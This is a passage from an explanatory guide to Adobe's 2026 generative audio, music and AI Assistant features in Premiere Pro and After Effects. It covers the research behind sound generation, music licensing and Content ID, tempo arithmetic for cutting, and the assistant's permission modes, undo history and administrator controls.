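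Better imitations also led to better effects. Background noise in the recording room mattered too, because the brightness curve picks it up when the performer is silent, and the model can carry it into the result. The curves could even add sounds that the prompt did not mention. With the prompt "forest ambience", random bursts of loudness turned into birdsong. The researchers attribute this to recordings of real forests, where sudden loud sounds are often birds.

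Adobe has not confirmed that Premiere uses Sketch2Sound, and neither its announcement nor its FAQ for the tool names a research paper. The closest link is a 2025 Adobe Research post, *When audio runs short, Premiere Pro extends ambience and room tone*, which says the audio part of Generative Extend shares a foundation with Adobe's sound effects model. The post features Justin Salamon, Oriol Nieto and Prem Seetharaman, three of Sketch2Sound's five authors, but doesn't mention the paper. A connection is likely, though the product may use a different or newer method.

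Adobe also promises less for the product than the paper demonstrates. It mentions rhythm, timing and intensity in its announcement, and "volume and energy" in its instructions for another version of the function, but in neither does it promise that the effect will follow the pitch of the voice. An editor who wants a rising whistle should therefore put "rising" in the prompt as well as performing it.

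### A soundscape from 15 seconds of video

Generate Soundscape works from the video, without a prompt or a performance. The editor marks a range beneath the video, and Premiere analyses up to 15 seconds of the footage above it. It returns two tracks of ambience, such as wind or room tone, and two tracks of sound effects timed to the action. Each of the four tracks comes in four variations.

Four variations on each of four tracks give 256 possible mixes, more than most editors will want to compare. Playing each of the 16 variations once takes four minutes for a 15-second scene, so it is quicker to choose the best variation on each track and then check how the four sound together. Since the tracks are separate, the editor can keep a convincing room tone and delete footsteps that are out of sync with the picture.

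Adobe describes the generated sound as a starting point that editors can build on and refine. For a scene longer than 15 seconds, an editor would have to generate the sound in parts, and the wind in the second part may not match the wind in the first. Generative Extend may help by lengthening a piece of ambience.

### Timing sounds to the picture

To generate footsteps for a silent video, a model has to detect that someone is walking and when each foot lands. Chen and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Adobe Research built MultiFoley, which does this using the silent video and an optional text prompt.

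MultiFoley generates sound in compressed form by removing noise, again at 40 frames a second. A second network, already trained to link video with sound, samples the picture eight times a second and summarises each sample as 512 numbers. The software stretches this sequence to match the audio's frame rate and attaches each summary to the audio frame from the same moment, so the model has information about the matching picture as it removes noise from each part of the sound. The text prompt enters separately and can affect the entire clip.

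The researchers trained the model on 168,000 online videos and 400,000 professional sound effects. The videos show how sound and picture fit together, though their audio is often noisy. The effects are clean but have no picture. They labelled the videos "low quality" and the effects "high quality", so that a user can ask for sound that follows a video but is as clean as a library recording.

Synchronisation is hard partly because the model learns from those online videos, in which some sounds have no visible cause. Someone may have added music to a clip, or a person behind the camera may be talking. Other causes are hidden from view, as when a hand covers the point where two objects touch or a driver changes gear inside a car. Even a visible impact can fall between two samples, because eight samples a second leave gaps of 125 milliseconds, or three film frames.

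Chen and colleagues report that MultiFoley struggles with multiple sound events and often confuses their timing. In the bakery, it might recognise both the dough and a tray but put the tray's clang where the dough's slap should be.

The researchers measured timing with another network that estimates the offset between sound and picture, and averaged the size of the offset over 8,702 videos. MultiFoley averaged 0.80 seconds, compared with 0.87 for the best of seven earlier systems and 1.25 for the worst. The videos' real soundtracks, after the same compression, averaged 0.62. In a smaller test, sound that the model had generated from text alone averaged 1.38.

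An offset of 0.62 seconds for real sound means the measure is imprecise, so MultiFoley's score does not imply that a typical effect comes 0.8 seconds late. The comparison shows that the picture helps a great deal. But the network estimates offsets in steps of 0.2 seconds, almost five film frames, so the test can't show whether a footstep lands on the right frame, a difference an editor would notice.

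Twenty people also compared MultiFoley with FoleyCrafter, an earlier system, and preferred MultiFoley's timing in 94.5 per cent of 400 comparisons. The researchers had chosen ten videos in which the timing of events was clear, and FoleyCrafter was among the weaker systems for timing in the automatic test. The result is good evidence of progress, but it shows little about how well MultiFoley would work on a crowded scene.

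Soundscape takes no prompt, so another experiment with MultiFoley is relevant to it. When the researchers removed MultiFoley's text input, its timing remained just as good, at 0.77 seconds, but its score for how well the sound fitted the video's category fell from 34.4 to 19.4.

Adobe has not said which model Soundscape uses. Salamon, Nieto and Seetharaman also worked on MultiFoley, but Adobe does not mention it in its announcement or release notes.

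### Hands-on results with generated sound

Simmons, who had also tried the video generator, tested the Soundscape beta for ProVideo Coalition. Simmons found some tracks "nice and usable", while others were out of sync or did not suit the scene. Simmons gave no count of good and bad results, and Adobe may have improved Soundscape before releasing it in November.

Digital Camera World's reporter heard similar flaws in Adobe's own demonstration, a video of a rally car in the desert with entirely AI-generated sound. The car changed gear at odd moments, and its tyres squealed far too loudly for a car sliding on dirt. The article does not specify which sounds came from Soundscape and which from other generators.

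These are the sort of faults one would expect from the research. The picture shows the car's movement but not the driver's hand on the gear lever, so a model has to invent the gear changes. Tyres squeal when cars slide on tarmac, so a model may have learned to associate that sound with any sliding car. The reporter was still impressed and thought the tool would be useful for rough edits and first drafts.

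Some of these errors are easy to fix. An editor can move a late thud a few frames earlier, or turn down a loud tyre sound if it is on its own track. Footsteps at the wrong pace take more work because the editor has to cut them apart and move each one. Switching to Generate Sound Effects and snapping the rhythm with a finger may be quicker. Version 27.0 can also stretch or shorten a sound without changing its pitch, which helps when an effect is slightly too long.

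The same version added a Sync to Video button to Generate Sound Effects. Adobe's release notes do not explain how it works. MultiFoley is best at taking the type of sound from a prompt and its timing from the picture, so the button could be more reliable than Soundscape for single effects. Neither review covers the button, since both predate it.

After trying the July beta, Simmons expected generated sound effects to be much more useful to many editors than generated video. The history of Foley supports this view, since audiences have long accepted coconut shells as the sound of hooves. A generated slap of dough only has to sound plausible and come at the right time, while generated video of the baker's shop has to look like the real shop.

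### Splitting a recording into its parts

Three other tools work on existing sound. Enhance Audio, Separate Crosstalk and a new version of automatic ducking were in public beta in September and moved to the regular release in November.

Digital Production argued that these tools may be more useful to working editors than a synthetic drone shot, because they deal with material that "already exists and is already bad". Noisy interviews are common, and an editor usually can't replace what the person said, whereas a missing aerial shot is often optional. Knoblach told Pennington that the repair tools were among users' most requested features, which also suggests that editors often need such help, though the claim comes from the company selling the tools. The magazine did not report testing how well the tools work, and it warned that editors still have to listen to the separated tracks.

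Enhance Audio relies on source separation. A single microphone in the bakery records the sum of everything in the room:

x(t) = d(t) + m(t) + a(t) + e(t)

Here d is the baker's dialogue, m is music from a radio, a is the hum of the ovens, and e is the clatter of trays. The file stores only the total, x, and countless combinations of the four could add up to it. Developers commonly train a network to separate such sounds by mixing clean recordings, having it recover the originals, and comparing its output with them. The network learns typical patterns, such as the pauses between syllables or the steadiness of a hum. Where the radio and the voice share the same frequencies at the same moment, it has to estimate how much of the sound belongs to each. Mistakes can leave traces of music behind the voice or make the voice sound thin.

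An earlier Adobe prototype, Project Sound Lift, split everyday recordings into speech, applause, laughter, music and other noises, according to the audio magazine Mix.

In Premiere, the editor selects a clip and turns on Enhance Audio in the Properties panel. Premiere splits the sound into dialogue, music, ambience and sound effects, each with its own level control. Dialogue also has controls for reverb and for the strength of the enhancement, which leaves the voice unchanged when set to zero. For example, an editor might mute music from a radio, halve the background noise of ovens so that the room doesn't sound unnaturally quiet, and leave the sound of trays as it is.

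Professional mixers usually want the parts as separate clips. ProVideo Coalition reported that Separate Sound Source, a companion feature in the September beta, could place them on their own tracks. Digital Production considered this important because it lets a mixer process each part differently or cut around a failure. The feature may still be in beta, so editors who depend on it may want to check that their version has it.

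According to Adobe's current help page, Enhance Audio separates the sources on the editor's own computer, and the editor chooses between two models for improving the speech. Enhance Speech V1 also runs on the computer, while V2 runs in the cloud and uses generative credits. A company that cannot upload its footage can therefore still use Enhance Audio if its editors select V1, which they can set as the default. Digital Production reported in September that the new model ran in the cloud and that only the older Enhance Speech worked offline, but the help page is newer and describes the released version.

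Some older limits of Enhance Speech may still apply. In January 2026, Adobe said that it supported only mono and stereo files and converted stereo clips to mono. That matters little for an interview, but a stereo recording of a crowd would lose its left-right separation. When Adobe first released the feature in Premiere, it also warned of poor results with whispers, singing, loud background music and overlapping speakers. The current help page does not mention these warnings, so a short test is worthwhile before processing a whole interview.

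### Overlapping speakers and automatic ducking

Separate Crosstalk splits a recording of two overlapping speakers into three tracks, one for each speaker and one for everything else. This is harder than separating speech from music, because two voices are much more alike. If the interviewer starts the next question before the baker has finished, and a single microphone records them both, the editor can mute the interviewer and keep the end of the baker's answer.

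The tool handles two speakers, so it may not work for a panel discussion. It runs in the cloud, on Adobe's Firefly audio service. Digital Production advised editors to isolate the problem passage first. If two people interrupt each other for eleven seconds, there is little reason to process the entire interview.

Ducking lowers the music when someone speaks and raises it again afterwards. Premiere does this with keyframes, which set the volume at particular moments. Adobe's *How to balance audio tracks with Auto Ducking in Premiere Pro* describes an older version of the feature, which placed the keyframes automatically but did not update them when the speech moved. If the editor moved the baker's answer by two seconds, the music still dipped at the old position until the editor generated the keyframes again.

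Since version 27.0, Premiere updates the ducking keyframes whenever the editor adds, trims, moves or mutes speech. Adobe's documentation mentions no cloud service for this. The option is on by default, and its switch is in the Essential Sound panel, above the Generate Keyframes button. An editor who has shaped the dips by hand may want to turn it off before moving clips, in case Premiere replaces the adjustments. Version 27.0 also fixed a fault in 26.5 that could make the ducking sensitivity control behave differently than in earlier versions.

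## Generating music to fit an edit

The bakery interview may also need music, perhaps a quiet guitar piece that plays over the opening shots and dips when the baker starts to speak. Generate Music makes such a piece from a written description. It moved from public beta to the regular version of Premiere in November 2026. Adobe promotes it as a way to avoid the trouble of licensing music.

### From a description to a choice of tracks

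The editor marks a range on an audio track, selects Generate Music and describes the mood, style or instruments. According to Adobe's instructions, a clip can last from one second to five minutes. For the bakery, the editor might type "warm acoustic guitar, unhurried, light hand percussion".

If the editor isn't sure what music to ask for, the Video to prompt option writes a description based on the footage above the marked range. Enhance prompt refines a description the editor has already typed. The editor can then leave the tempo on automatic or set it in beats per minute (BPM), and can ask for a loop, which repeats without an obvious join.

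ProVideo Coalition reported that the September beta can generate music either as a loop or as a piece with an intro and an outro. Adobe's current instructions mention only a Loop setting, so leaving it off probably produces the second kind. Each request returns four variations, as with sound effects, according to Digital Production.

A written prompt can convey a scene's mood, but it is a poor way to specify the frame at which a tray lands on the counter. Accounts of an earlier version in the Firefly web app differ on how closely its music followed the picture. Adobe Research wrote in November 2025 that the clips "automatically synchronize with the video", but The Letter Two's *Adobe Firefly Adds AI-Powered Soundtrack and Speech Generation* (2025) reported that users had to line up the music with the action by hand. Both can be true if Adobe meant overall length and mood, the two things it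 now says the music matches. An editor who wants a drum hit when the tray lands will probably have to move the music clip or the cut.

### How tempo and length affect the cuts

Many editors cut on the beat, especially in trailers, adverts and montages. It helps to know the tempo in advance, because the tempo determines where the beats fall:

seconds per bar = beats per bar × 60 ÷ BPM

A bar is a short group of beats, usually four in popular music. At 120 BPM, a beat lasts half a second and a four-beat bar lasts two seconds. A 30-second opening has 60 beats, or 15 bars. An editor who cuts every two bars changes the shot every four seconds.

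However, if you cut every two bars, 15 bars give seven four-second shots with two seconds left over. A 15-bar piece may also seem to stop one bar early, because much popular music moves in phrases of four or eight bars. Entering a slightly different tempo solves both problems, as the table shows for the same 30 seconds.

| Tempo (BPM) | Beats in 30 seconds | Bars of four | Time between cuts every two bars |
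|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 48 | 12 | 5 seconds |
| 112 | 56 | 14 | 4.29 seconds |
| 120 | 60 | 15 | 4 seconds |
| 128 | 64 | 16 | 3.75 seconds |

At 128 BPM, the opening has exactly 16 bars and eight equal shots. At 96 BPM, it has 12 bars and six longer shots, which might suit kneading better.

A small error in tempo adds up. If the editor asks for 120 BPM and the music plays at 118, the beat that should fall at 28 seconds arrives almost half a second late. Neither Adobe's instructions nor the reviews give figures for how accurately the model keeps to a requested tempo, so it is worth checking a beat near the end of the clip as well as one near the start. The first strong beat may also come slightly after the clip begins, and the editor then has to move the whole clip.

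Length matters because a piece of music normally needs an ending. To fill 30 seconds with a three-minute library track, an editor has to join its opening to its final bars or fade it out. A generated piece can be 30 seconds long from the start. If the director later shortens the opening to 26 seconds, the editor can remove two bars from the middle of the 120 BPM version, which takes out exactly four seconds and keeps the ending. The editor can also generate a new 26-second piece, but the tune may be different.

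Loops are useful when a scene runs longer than five minutes or its length is still changing. A loop normally needs a whole number of bars, or the rhythm breaks each time it restarts. At 120 BPM, a 32-second range holds 16 bars, while a 31-second range ends halfway through one. Adobe's instructions don't cover how the tool handles such a range, so an editor may want to choose a length that holds a whole number of bars.

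### One reviewer's test

There appears to be no independent test of Generate Music inside Premiere. The closest is TechRadar's *Adobe Firefly just added three new AI audio tools*, for which reviewer Steve Clark used the Firefly web app version in August 2026.

Clark uploaded a 27-second clip from a product review. Firefly suggested a calm, ambient electronic piece for a product demonstration and produced four tracks within a couple of seconds. Clark found them "a bit generic" but usable in a hurry. After adding terms such as "jazz" and "cinematic" and raising the energy setting from low to medium, Clark called the results "a big improvement". Clark thought even the first tracks would suit a product demo or a business explainer, but did not expect the audio tools to replace professional composers soon.

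This is one person's opinion of music for one short clip, without a comparison against library tracks. Clark also used the web app, which has settings for energy and for a slow, medium or fast tempo, while Premiere accepts an exact BPM. Still, Clark's experience suggests that the first prompt is only a starting point. Adobe's *Generate music for videos* adds that contradictory terms, such as a calm mood with heavy metal, can give unpredictable results in which one term overrides the other. The web app accepted prompts only in English when Adobe last updated that guide in August.

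### The Firefly Music Model and Generate Soundtrack

In February 2024, Adobe previewed Project Music GenAI Control, a research prototype that generated music from text and then let the user edit it (Adobe, 2024). In October 2025, it released a public beta of Generate Soundtrack in the Firefly web app, which made instrumental music for an uploaded video. Users could fill in a sentence with a mood, a style and a purpose. Alexandru Costin, Adobe's head of generative AI, compared this method to the word game Mad Libs.

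Generate Music is almost certainly Generate Soundtrack under a new name. Adobe's *Generate soundtrack for an uploaded video*, updated in June 2026, gives nearly the same instructions as the August guide to Generate Music. On 20 August, Adobe (2026) released Generate Music to all Firefly users and said it ran on the Firefly Music Model. ProVideo Coalition says the Premiere version uses the same model.

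It is less clear whether the model itself changed. Music Business Worldwide's *Adobe’s new Firefly can create ‘custom, fully-licensed’ AI soundtracks for video* reported at the 2025 launch that Generate Soundtrack used the Firefly Audio Model, the name Adobe now uses for its sound-effects model. Adobe may have trained a separate model for music or renamed the old one.

Adobe describes the tool as a source of instrumental background music. Asked about the training data, Costin told The Verge that "we purchased music and voice from IP owners" (*Adobe’s new AI audio tools can add soundtracks and voice-overs to videos*). Adobe Research also wrote that the company trained Generate Soundtrack on licensed data. Neither statement identifies the sellers, the amount of music or what the musicians received.

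Adobe buys its training data, unlike the music generators Suno and Udio, which record companies have sued for training on their recordings without permission. In July 2026, a German court ruled that Suno had infringed copyright, in a case brought by the collecting society GEMA, according to The Next Web's *Adobe Firefly can now generate music, speech and sound effects*. Licensed training data reduces the risk of a similar dispute over how Adobe built its model, but a generated melody could still resemble an existing song.

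### Why music for video needs a licence

A synchronization right, or sync right, is the right to combine a piece of music with moving pictures. If the editor wants to use a well-known pop song under the bakery shots, they need a sync licence from whoever controls the composition, usually a music publisher. Buying the song or subscribing to a streaming service only covers listening. Using the original recording also requires a master licence, usually from a record company. If the editor hires a band to record a new version, they don't need the master licence but still need the sync licence.

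These licences often specify the country, the period and the type of media. A bakery that licenses music for a film on its website may need a new agreement to use the film as a television advert. Music libraries make this easier by offering both permissions together for a set price, but their licences can have limits too.

9to5Mac reported that in an Adobe-supported survey by Berklee College of Music, 43.2 per cent of video creators, musicians and marketers named legal and copyright risks as the main barrier to using music. Another 38.9 per cent named licensing costs. Adobe has a commercial interest in these figures, but they help explain why its advertising emphasises rights.

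### What Adobe grants with a generated track

Adobe's broadest promise, made in its September announcement, is that the music is "commercially safe, with synchronization rights across any type of media". By "commercially safe", Adobe means roughly that it trained the model on material it had the right to use. On its product page, *Free AI music generator*, Adobe also calls the music royalty-free, allows uses from personal posts to national advertising, and says it claims no ownership of the tracks.

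Adobe (2026) is more cautious in its product-specific terms for generative AI, in force since 23 April 2026. It treats the output as the user's own content but gives no warranty that the output will not infringe other people's rights. It also warns that other users may receive the same or similar output, and that intellectual property law may not protect the result. These terms apply alongside Adobe's General Terms of Use and have no separate clause on synchronization.

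For most projects, the promise and the contract are consistent enough. The editor needs no further licence from Adobe to move the bakery film from a website to television. But Adobe can only grant rights that it holds. If the guitar melody turned out to copy a published song, the song's owner could still object, whatever Adobe had said about sync rights.

The warning about protection matters most to a client who wants a signature tune, and hardly at all for background music in a single interview. A bakery chain, for example, could use a generated tune in every advert and still be unable to stop a competitor from using an almost identical one.

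Adobe offers some business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them against infringement claims and pay certain costs. Under the April terms, it applies only to particular team and enterprise plans and to features on a separate list. Adobe limits its total liability to US$10,000 for each output or claim. Adobe also excludes claims that arise from changing the output or combining it with other material. An editor who trims the music and places it under pictures has changed it and combined it with other material, although a claim about the melody alone might fall outside the exclusion.

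The list of eligible features changes. The October 2024 version included only image features (Adobe, 2024), so a company that needs cover for music should check the current list.

### Will generated music trigger copyright flags?

Adobe said in its August announcement that music from the tool can accompany a video anywhere "without worrying about takedowns", and it promises "no worries about content getting flagged" on its product page. Neither statement includes figures on how many uploaded tracks have drawn a copyright claim.

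Licensed training data doesn't fully protect a generated track from copyright claims, because automatic matching systems don't check training data. YouTube's Content ID, for example, compares the sound of an upload with reference recordings supplied by rights holders. It reduces each recording to a fingerprint, a compact pattern that remains recognisable after compression or small changes. When the fingerprints match, the rights holder can block the video, collect its advertising income or track its audience. Because the system compares only sound, even a properly licensed track can draw a claim.

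A newly generated piece should match existing recordings far less often than a famous song would, but a match is still possible. The model might produce a passage very close to a recording in YouTube's reference collection. Or another Adobe user might receive a similar track, release it as their own music and have a distributor add it to the collection. YouTube requires exclusive rights for reference recordings, but people can register material by mistake. The first user could then receive a claim over music they had generated legitimately.

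In *Firefly Generate Soundtrack (Free Credits)*, a post on Adobe's forum, Malaka_Shashiranga5641 (2025) asked for confirmation that generated tracks would not trigger Content ID claims. The only reply said the music was free to use in any way, including commercially, but did not mention Content ID.

The magazine Digital Production calls Adobe's statements about commercial safety and sync rights "vendor claims" that do not replace a production's own clearance process. Clearance means checking and recording who controls each piece of music and how the production may use it. Broadcasters and distributors often want this in writing because they may receive any complaint. Adobe's terms make the user responsible for the output and offer no warranty against infringement.

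An editor can keep a generated track's prompt, date and chosen variation, along with a copy of the terms that applied that day. Uploading the finished video privately before release can also reveal a copyright match while there is still time to change the music. A video that passes this check can still be matched later, because rights holders keep adding recordings to the reference collection.

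## The AI Assistant in After Effects and Premiere

The AI Assistant in Premiere and After Effects is meant for tasks that take up much of an editor's time, such as naming clips, sorting them into folders and marking the useful answers in an interview. The generators in Premiere, by contrast, make new pictures and sound.

### From a request to changes in the project

Suppose the crew at the bakery filmed 140 clips, which the camera named C0001 to C0140. The editor opens the assistant's chat panel from Premiere's Window menu and types "Organize this footage into bins by scene", one of Adobe's example requests.

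Assistants of this kind normally rely on a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives the request and a list of functions the program offers, such as creating a bin or moving a clip. It returns the name of a function and the details that function needs, such as the name "Scene 3" for a new bin. The program runs the function and sends back the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. Developers call each of these steps a tool call.

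Adobe describes much the same process in its overview of the Premiere assistant, but without the technical details. Under each response, the editor can open a section called Reasoning, which shows how the assistant interpreted the request, the steps it planned, and the Premiere tools and AI models it used. If the assistant took "scene" to mean a location but the editor meant the scene number on the slate (the board filmed at the start of a take), the misunderstanding should be visible there.

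The assistant gets information about a project through Premiere's tools. According to Adobe, this information includes clips, bins, sequences, metadata, transcripts and the results of Media Intelligence, a local analysis of what the footage contains. ProVideo Coalition reported in June that the assistant can also inspect frames more closely when necessary. The editor can attach a shooting script as a text file or PDF, add a reference image, or paste in clips from the timeline. Some of the tools run on the editor's computer, while others send media to the cloud.

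Adobe does not disclose which language model interprets the requests and refers only to its Firefly models and partner models. Customers cannot connect their own model. If a request that worked in November gives a different result in January, the cause could be a new model, a changed tool, or the normal variation in a language model's answers.

### Editable work and finished media

A video model outputs finished frames, so a ten-second title animation at 24 frames a second is 240 images. A misspelt word is part of the image in every frame where it appears, and correcting it may mean regenerating the whole animation, with other unwanted changes.

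The After Effects assistant can instead edit a text layer directly, so the artist can correct the spelling later by typing, without changing the movement. *Adobe Adds Generative Video, Music, Smarter Audio, and an AI Assistant*, from the photography site Fstoppers, describes the assistant as another way of operating After Effects, designed more for technical and organisational work than for finished visuals. Digital Production considered it the most exciting part of the September release and stressed that its output is still a project with native, editable parts.

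Both assistants can also generate video from the same panel, using Firefly or a partner model. In Premiere, the assistant picks a model from those the company's administrator allows, unless the request specifies one. An editor whose client accepts only Firefly should therefore name it in the request.

### Reorganising an inherited After Effects project

A composition is the After Effects counterpart of a sequence. It holds layers of footage, text and shapes, each with its own position, timing and effects. Artists often place one composition, called a pre-comp, inside another, where it behaves like a single layer. After months of work, a project can contain hundreds of layers and several compositions with uninformative names like "Comp 14 copy 3".

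An artist who inherits such a project may spend a long time finding out what each part does. The assistant can help because it works across the whole project, not only the composition on screen. ProVideo Coalition reported in September that the assistant can review the project, propose a new structure and apply it once the user approves.

Adobe's *Use After Effects AI Assistant* (2026) gives the sample requests "rename these layers by what they show" and "color-code my compositions by type". Users can limit the job by first selecting layers, compositions or folders. If nothing is selected, the assistant organises the whole project.

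Renaming carries some risk because code in one layer, called an expression, may refer to another layer by name. Adobe lists a function that renames an item and updates the expressions that refer to it. A studio's own scripts may also look for a composition by name, such as "MASTER_16x9", and the function would not necessarily update those.

In *After Effects 27*, a sceptical account of the November release, Beier (2026) joked that the assistant can tidy six years of mess without asking what the mess is for. An untidy project can contain decisions that only its maker understands, such as a hidden layer kept for the French version. An artist who knows of any should mention them in the request.

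Only reorganising a project shouldn't change the picture, so the result is fairly easy to check. The artist can render an important composition before and after, then place one render over the other in Difference mode, which subtracts their colours. Identical frames come out black. This catches a broken link that affects the picture, though it doesn't show whether the new folders make sense.

### Writing and repairing expressions

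An expression is a short piece of JavaScript that controls a property of a layer, such as its position, rotation or opacity. Artists use expressions to create movement that would otherwise take many keyframes, or to let one control affect several layers. Many motion designers know After Effects well but don't write code, so they copy expressions from tutorials and struggle when one fails.

To use the assistant, the artist selects the layer and property, then types a request such as "write an expression that loops this animation" or "explain this expression". According to ProVideo Coalition, the assistant can write the JavaScript, build sliders to control it, and list the parameters in a table. After Effects users call this combination of code and controls a rig.

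In Adobe's press demonstration, Jason Druss used the assistant to turn a Photoshop file into a collage in the style of 1990s stop-motion animation. In stop-motion, an animator photographs an object, moves it slightly and photographs it again, so it appears to jump from pose to pose. The collage had six photo frames, each in its own pre-comp. A single prompt produced expressions for all six, with sliders for settings including the frame rate, the wobble, the spread of the stack and the messiness of the path.

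Neither ProVideo Coalition nor Digital Production printed the code, but a few lines are enough for the basic wobble. The artist first adds a null, an invisible layer that can hold controls, and names it "Controls". It needs three sliders, called "Frame Rate", "Wiggle Frequency" and "Wiggle Amount". The following expression then goes on the Position property of each photo:

```javascript
var c = thisComp.layer("Controls");
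var rate = c.effect("Frame Rate")("Slider");
var freq = c.effect("Wiggle Frequency")("Slider");
var amount = c.effect("Wiggle Amount")("Slider");
posterizeTime(rate);
wiggle(freq, amount);
```

The first line finds the layer called "Controls" in the current composition. The next three read the values of its sliders, which might be 12, 4 and 10.

The line with `posterizeTime` makes After Effects recalculate the photo's position only 12 times a second and hold it still in between. The rest of the composition plays at its normal rate.

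The last line uses `wiggle` to add a random offset to the photo's original position. The photo swings about four times a second and moves up to about 10 pixels horizontally and vertically. Because this is the final line, its result becomes the photo's position.

Without `posterizeTime`, the photo would drift smoothly, as if floating on water. With it, the photo jumps between poses. In a composition that runs at 24 frames a second, 12 updates a second hold each pose for 24 ÷ 12 = 2 frames:

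| Frame | Time in the composition (seconds) | Time used for the wobble (seconds) | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | A |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.000 | A |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 | B |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.083 | B |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.167 | C |
| 5 | 0.208 | 0.167 | C |

Animators call this working "on twos", and it is common in drawn and stop-motion animation. Moving the Frame Rate slider to 8 holds each pose for three frames and makes the movement choppier. At 10, each pose would last 2.4 frames, so After Effects holds some poses for two frames and others for three. The unevenness may suit a handmade look, but a frame rate that divides evenly into 24 gives a steadier rhythm.

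All six photos can share this expression and still move differently, because After Effects gives each layer its own random pattern. A similar expression on the Rotation property, with its own amount slider set to 2, would tilt each photo by up to about two degrees. Digital Production noted adjustable controls for frame rate, wiggle frequency, position and rotation in the demonstration, similar to the controls in this example. The spread and path controls would need more code, since they presumably affect where the photos lie and how they travel.

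The assistant can also help share a rig with a Premiere editor. It can expose chosen controls and export the composition as a Motion Graphics template, a package whose text and settings the editor can change in Premiere. The editor could then reduce the wobble without opening the After Effects project or reading any code.

Expressions often break when someone reuses part of a project. If an artist copies one of the photos into a composition that has no "Controls" layer, the first line of the code fails. The artist can ask the assistant to explain the error and write a fix.

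One way to stop the error is to copy the "Controls" layer into the new composition. Another is to replace the three sliders with fixed numbers, but this leaves the photo without controls, which the artist may not notice until a client asks for less movement.

Digital Production advises experienced users to check whether a rig survives changes in timing and whether the next artist will understand it. In a composition at 25 frames a second, for example, the wobble's 12 updates no longer divide the frames evenly, so one pose each second lasts three frames and the others last two. The code runs without an error, so someone has to spot the hitch by eye.

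### What the assistant does in Premiere

The Premiere assistant deals mainly with clips and sequences. Adobe lists four groups of tasks:

| Stage | Documented tasks | Possible use in the bakery film |
|---|---|---|
| Organising | Create bins, move and rename clips, apply colour labels | Put interviews, bread shots and street views in separate bins |
| Preparing | Generate transcripts, detect slates, add markers | Mark each place where the interviewer asks a question |
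| Assembling | Create stringouts, build rough assemblies | Place the answers about the family's history in order |
| Refining | Create captions and masks, add effects, reframe footage, apply colour grading | Make a captioned vertical version for phones |

A stringout is a sequence of clips laid end to end, often all the usable takes on one subject, which the editor then cuts down. A rough assembly is closer to a film, with the material in a possible running order. A mask limits an effect to part of the picture, so the editor can, for example, brighten the baker's face without brightening the window.

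Several of these tasks depend on the transcript. If the transcription turns "rye" into "right", a search for the baker's remarks about rye bread may miss an answer. *Automation Agent for Premiere* (Möhl, 2026) describes another company's agent that proofreads transcripts, attaches confidence levels to its corrections and asks for human approval. Editors should correct names and technical terms in the transcript before they have Adobe's assistant select clips by what people say.

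In both programs, editors can save instructions for recurring jobs as a custom skill. A studio might have one that creates its usual bins and names each clip by scene, take and camera. A conventional script runs the same commands every time, but the assistant interprets a skill's written instructions again for each project, so it may handle unexpected material better, though its results may also vary. If a naming rule has no exceptions, a script or Premiere's batch tools may be safer.

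An editor can keep separate chats for separate tasks. Premiere stores the chats with the project and shows them only while that project is open. Adobe says colleagues cannot yet share conversations, so an assistant editor who hands over a project should still leave notes.

### Permissions, undo and the off switch

In Premiere, the editor can switch between three permission modes at any time. "Always ask permission" requires approval before every action. "Only ask before disk and generative actions" requires approval only before the assistant writes files or generates media. "Never ask permission" lets the assistant act without approval.

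The intermediate mode gives some protection against unwanted files and generation costs, but less against unwanted edits, because the assistant can move clips or rebuild a sequence without asking. An editor with a finished cut open may prefer to use the strictest setting or duplicate the sequence first.

The AI Assistant in After Effects asks before each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Beier mocked automatic approval as an option for people who want a language model to reorganise their production project while they make coffee. The risk is small on a copy of a project, but approving each step is worth the extra clicks when the user is working on the only copy on the day of delivery.

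Both assistants record their edits in the program's normal undo history. Premiere also has an Undo button in the assistant panel that reverses the edits from the last exchange. In After Effects, Undo reverses one change at a time, even when one request made several changes. Reversing a request that renamed 60 layers could take 60 steps, so it is quicker to return to a copy saved beforehand.

Adobe promotes the fact that editors can keep working in Premiere while the assistant runs in the background, but this can complicate undoing. ProVideo Coalition warned at the beta launch that the editor's and the assistant's changes go into the same history, in the order they happen. If the assistant renames clips while the editor trims a scene, undoing the renaming can also undo the trims. Adobe may have improved this since June, though its current documentation still describes a shared history. It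 seems unwise to edit during a large request before testing how undo behaves.

The Premiere assistant can also write to a scratchpad, a working space on the editor's disk, to create caption files and support tasks such as masks, grading, reframing and audio edits. Adobe's description of undo covers edits made in Premiere, so undoing a request may not delete its files from the scratchpad. The description also doesn't mention refunding the credits a request used.

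Administrators can use Adobe's Admin Console to turn off the AI Assistant. The setting also affects AI assistants in other Adobe programs, but it leaves Premiere's other generative features on. A company that wants to prevent staff from generating video therefore has to restrict the Generative Media Tool separately. Changes can take up to 15 minutes to reach users, who then see the message "Disabled by organization" in the panel.

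Adobe's instructions conflict on whether After Effects has its own role or shares Premiere's setting, so an administrator who needs the assistant turned off should check both programs on a user's machine. Administrators can't yet export users' chat histories, so a company has no simple central record of what staff asked the assistant to do. Adobe is considering allowing exports.

### Hands-on tests

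Digital Anarchy, which makes the skin-smoothing video plug-in Beauty Box, tried the Premiere assistant in the 26.5 beta, before the September release. The company reported in *Adobe Premiere Pro’s AI Assistant + Beauty Box* that when a user asked to improve skin, the assistant could identify Beauty Box as a suitable tool, apply it and suggest settings. It could also automate repetitive work with the plug-in across a timeline.

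This suggests that the assistant can work with at least some plug-ins made outside Adobe. However, Digital Anarchy sells the plug-in and chose the task, and it said some of the results depended on having "the right prompts". The assistant might have more difficulty with a less well-known plug-in.

No Film School wrote about the Premiere assistant in November. *A Quick Look at How Adobe's New AI Assistant* (gen-ai.news, 2026) summarizes the article, which covers how to open the panel, what tasks it supports and how Adobe charges for it through generative credits. The summary mentions no trial on a real project. It says the supported tasks are mostly repetitive and require little creative judgment, and concludes that the benefit is unproven outside controlled demonstrations.

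Other written coverage from September to December has similar limits. ProVideo Coalition's September account of the photo collage comes from Adobe's press demonstration, so it shows that the assistant can build a complex rig, but not how often it fails. Several After Effects and Premiere specialists, including SternFX, Jake In Motion and Cut to the Point, have published video reviews. These reviews predate the November versions, and ProVideo Coalition's August roundup lists them without reporting their findings.

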